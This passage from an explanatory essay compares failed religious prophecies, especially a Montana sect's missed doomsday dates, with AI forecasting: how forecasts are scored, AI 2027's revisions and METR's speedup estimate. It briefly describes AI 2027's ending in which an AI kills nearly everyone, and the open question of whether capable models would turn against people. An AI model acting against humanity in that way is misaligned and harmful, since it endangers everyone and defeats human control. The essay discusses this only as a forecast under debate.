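| Something else fulfilled the prediction | In 1980 Jensen said that reporters' phone calls from around the world fulfilled a verse in Revelation |
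| The leaders miscalculated | Chase decided that a biblical "season" of three months separated his date in November 1992 from the bombing of the World Trade Center in February 1993 |
| It was a prediction and not a prophecy | Prophecies came from God, but the leaders only interpreted them and could make mistakes |
| The leaders had a duty to warn | If New York had been destroyed while they kept silent, they would have been to blame |
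| God granted a reprieve | The sect needed more time to find the 144,000 people who would enter God's kingdom |
| God was testing the members | Jensen later called the 1980 date "God's fire drill" |

Jensen and Chase behaved much as Festinger would have expected. They issued press releases after each failed prediction, gave interviews and urged members to recruit. In October 1994 Chase claimed "a 100 percent track record."

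Ordinary members did not follow their example. Balch, Farnsworth and Wilkins, whose study of the 1980 date came out in 1983, set out to confirm Festinger's findings but reported the opposite. The sect met all five of his conditions, yet it stopped recruiting. At the first meeting after the failure, Jensen brought a large box of books for members to hand out, and nobody took one. Attendance fell sharply, but nobody left the sect for six months, and those who eventually left usually blamed doctrine or personal quarrels.

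Members then learned to protect themselves from disappointment. Before the comet was due in 1986, they were saying that Jensen was only a man and that God might be testing them again. They built no shelters, and the morning after the prediction failed, they went to work. By the 1990s the leaders were using the same disclaimers and predicting smaller disasters. The sect busied itself with committees, a choir and a television show. One former officer said that members had become "desensitized" and would have been shocked if a prediction had come true. Those who had lived through 1980 were the least likely to take later dates seriously.

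This was one sect that probably never had more than 200 members, so it can't show how often groups react this way. But Balch's team attended meetings for years and, unlike Riecken, didn't steer them, so their evidence is better than Festinger's. The split between leaders and members also makes sense, because Jensen's authority depended on having been right, whereas members who stopped believing in dates could keep their faith and friends and still go to the weekly potluck.

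### Do such groups usually survive?

Melton argues that religious groups rarely collapse after a failed date because a wider faith and friendships hold their members together. Members reinterpret the predicted event as an invisible one and then comfort each other, and in his view "times of testing tend to strengthen, not destroy, religious groups." The sociologist Lorne Dawson reviewed the evidence in 1999 and, though critical of Festinger's study, agreed that many groups survive.

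In a second article, *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal* (2025), Kelly rejects Melton's and Dawson's conclusion. He attributes it partly to survivorship bias, the error of studying only the groups that lasted because those that collapsed left few traces. If 100 groups each set a date and 80 of them dissolved when the prediction failed, a scholar who arrived ten years later might find all 20 survivors but only four of the others. The scholar would conclude that 83% of groups (20 of 24) survive a failed prophecy, when the true figure is 20%.

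Kelly also says that, even without this correction, published case studies point to collapse as the most common outcome. Of five groups that Melton cites as survivors, he found that two broke up at once, one lost many members, and nobody can verify what happened to another. Both Melton and Dawson had counted Martin's group as a survivor. Dawson also listed a Canadian group that, according to his own source, no longer existed.

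The criticism of those lists is convincing, but the title *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal* goes further than the evidence. Small new religious groups often die young whether or not they set a date, and Kelly notes that flying saucer clubs of the 1950s seldom lasted long. To show that a failed prediction killed a group, a researcher would have to compare it with similar groups that never made one. Kelly's more useful finding is that groups that draw their predictions from a widely accepted source, such as the Bible, do better after a failure than those that rely on one person's revelations. Miller's followers could decide that he had misread the Bible and keep their faith in it, while Martin's followers had relied on her revelations alone.

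### Why AI forecasts seldom fail cleanly

Unlike a prophecy that names a day, most forecasts about AI spread probability over many years, so they do not meet Festinger's third and fourth conditions. *situational awareness a two year scorecard*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that forecasters on the website Metaculus gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and 50% by 2033. If 2029 passes without AGI, they will not have been wrong, because they had put the chance of that at 75%. But they should lower their chance of AGI by 2033 from a half to a third, because only 25 of the remaining 75 percentage points fall in the years up to 2033.

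A missed date is also evidence about which forecasters to trust. If one forecaster gave an event a 90% chance of happening by a certain date, another gave it 20%, and it did not happen, the outcome was eight times as likely under the second forecast (80% against 10%). Comparing dozens of forecasts this way is a fair test of the forecasters. No comparable test exists for a prophecy that believers say God has fulfilled in heaven.

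In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The public and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments) underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. For example, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach combined yearly revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the companies had reached $100 billion by July. Even Todd, who was more optimistic than most, predicted that models would solve only 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of the year, and they reached 94% by September.

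These results contradict the idea that AI forecasters are like prophets whose dates keep slipping. According to the Effective Altruism Forum post, the median expert forecast for AGI has also moved closer over a longer period, from about 2060 to about 2033 in six years, though definitions vary. But Todd scored predictions of test results and revenue and could not score predictions of extinction or abundance. Being right about revenue is weak evidence of being right about those.

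### The record of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known forecast with a year in its title. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had worked at OpenAI. The scenario, published in April 2025, describes a company that automates its programming and then its research during 2027, and has superintelligence by the end of that year. In one ending, developers slow down and humans keep control, while in the other they race on and the AI eventually kills nearly everyone. The team said it was aiming for accuracy but was depicting only one of many possible futures.

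Readers took the title of AI 2027 as a predicted date, so in November 2025 the team added a note that its medians were later than 2027. The median is the date by which a forecaster thinks the event has an even chance of having happened, and it can fall well after the single most likely year if there is a long tail of slower outcomes. In January 2026, the AI Futures Project, the organization behind the scenario, published a post about how its forecasts had changed, subtitled "Correcting common misunderstandings."

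The team's own forecasts have moved both earlier and later. The table uses two milestones defined by the team. An automated coder has arrived when a leading AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. A superhuman AI researcher has arrived when such a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the world's best human researchers working without AI.

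| When | Forecast |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2027 is the most likely year for AGI, with later medians |
| End of 2025 | Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder is late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder is mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo gives a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 |
| November 2026 | All of the forecasters think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development |

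In February 2026, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the speed in the scenario. At that rate, events that the scenario sets in December 2027 would happen around May 2029. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) then moved their predicted dates earlier in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* because the length of coding tasks AI could complete was doubling about every four months rather than every five and a half. By August the dates had changed only slightly, but Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, had added methods based on companies' revenue and on how much AI speeds up their programmers.

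The team's revisions differ from Chase's in Montana because the team said beforehand what evidence it would use, and outsiders could check that evidence. Forecasters at FutureSearch, a company that had studied the team's models before publication, also changed their view. They had thought the scenario far-fetched and expected research bottlenecks and government intervention to delay it, but a year later they wrote that many of its specific predictions seemed "scarily close" to reality.

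The latest revision relies heavily on one estimate from the evaluator METR. In November 2026, after 11 weeks of research inside Anthropic, METR estimated that the company's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the extra speed. That means AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this speedup is five months ahead of the scenario.

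凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, notes that METR's estimate of the acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under different assumptions. At 1.1, the same calculation puts AI's contribution at only 1.08, which is hardly an acceleration. The public version of METR's report also leaves out the evidence for ruling out growth in computing power as the cause. Lifland and colleagues say they published quickly because of the urgency and may have made errors, though they think these are very unlikely to change their main conclusions.

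In December 2026, *AI 2027* looks better than it did at the start of the year, and better than most forecasts from 2025. But its most important claims, about what happens after AI takes over research, remain untested.

### If a forecast is late

When a predicted date passes, the best-supported result is that believers reinterpret the prediction. This happened in Port Gibson, in the fallout shelters and in Montana, and it could happen with AI forecasts because people don't agree on what AGI means. According to the Effective Altruism Forum post, Elon Musk has predicted AGI by the end of 2026. If a model can prove famous theorems by January 1, 2027, his supporters could say he was right, while critics could cite everything it can't do as evidence that he was wrong.

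Some excuses for a failed prediction are legitimate. Jensen said that God had granted a reprieve, and a campaigner might say in 2030 that a slowdown had prevented the disaster. The second claim could be true, and people could check whether governments or companies had slowed down. Lifland and colleagues stated their exception for a deliberate slowdown in advance, so it is a condition of the forecast. It is harder to check whether the milestones have been reached. A superhuman AI researcher is defined by a choice that no company is ever likely to face, so in late 2027 people may still disagree about whether one exists.

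A missed date could also make the public ignore later warnings that are sound. No prominent AI forecast has yet failed clearly enough to test this, but there is some evidence from other kinds of warnings. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in 2009 that tornadoes killed and injured more Americans in areas where a larger share of warnings had been false alarms, presumably because people there had become slower to take shelter. Tornado warnings are frequent, though, and most people will experience only a few predicted dates for AGI. The Montana sect, whose members stopped acting on their belief without renouncing it, suggests what might happen after many failed dates.

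Desperate acts are the most alarming possibility, but they have the weakest general support. The Xhosa killed more cattle after each failed date, and the leader of Aum Shinrikyo turned to violence partly to make his prophecy come true. Most of the groups in this record prayed, argued or drifted apart. Nobody appears to have attacked anyone because an AI forecast failed to come true on time, and someone who fears extinction has good reason to welcome a delay. A person who has spent their pension because they expected AI to bring abundance is in a worse position, much like Fitzpatrick, and would probably end up in debt.

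### If a forecast comes early

Studies of failed prophecy barely cover predictions that come true ahead of schedule, which is closer to what people who followed AI in 2026 experienced. 凤凰网 reports that when Kokotajlo shared his team's new forecast on November 11, he wrote that he felt fear, grief and anger. He evidently did not feel vindicated, though he had every reason to. By contrast, people whose authority depends on a prophecy, such as Chase, announce each apparent success in a press release.

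When AI advances faster than predicted, people have less time to prepare. For example, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic's models off the market in June without an agreed test for when a model is too dangerous, and young mathematicians are rethinking careers they chose when machines were far weaker. But these harms come from the technology rather than from expecting it. If officials and universities had believed the faster forecasts sooner, they could have prepared better, which might have prevented some of the damage.

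A forecast that comes true early can also do harm by lending authority to its other claims. Someone who sees that *AI 2027* was right about the speed of research may conclude that it is right about extinction as well. But METR's measurements of how fast Anthropic's models improve are little evidence of whether a more capable model would turn against people. Readers who treat the whole scenario as confirmed would be making the same mistake as those who declared it refuted in early 2026, when progress was running at 65% of the predicted speed.
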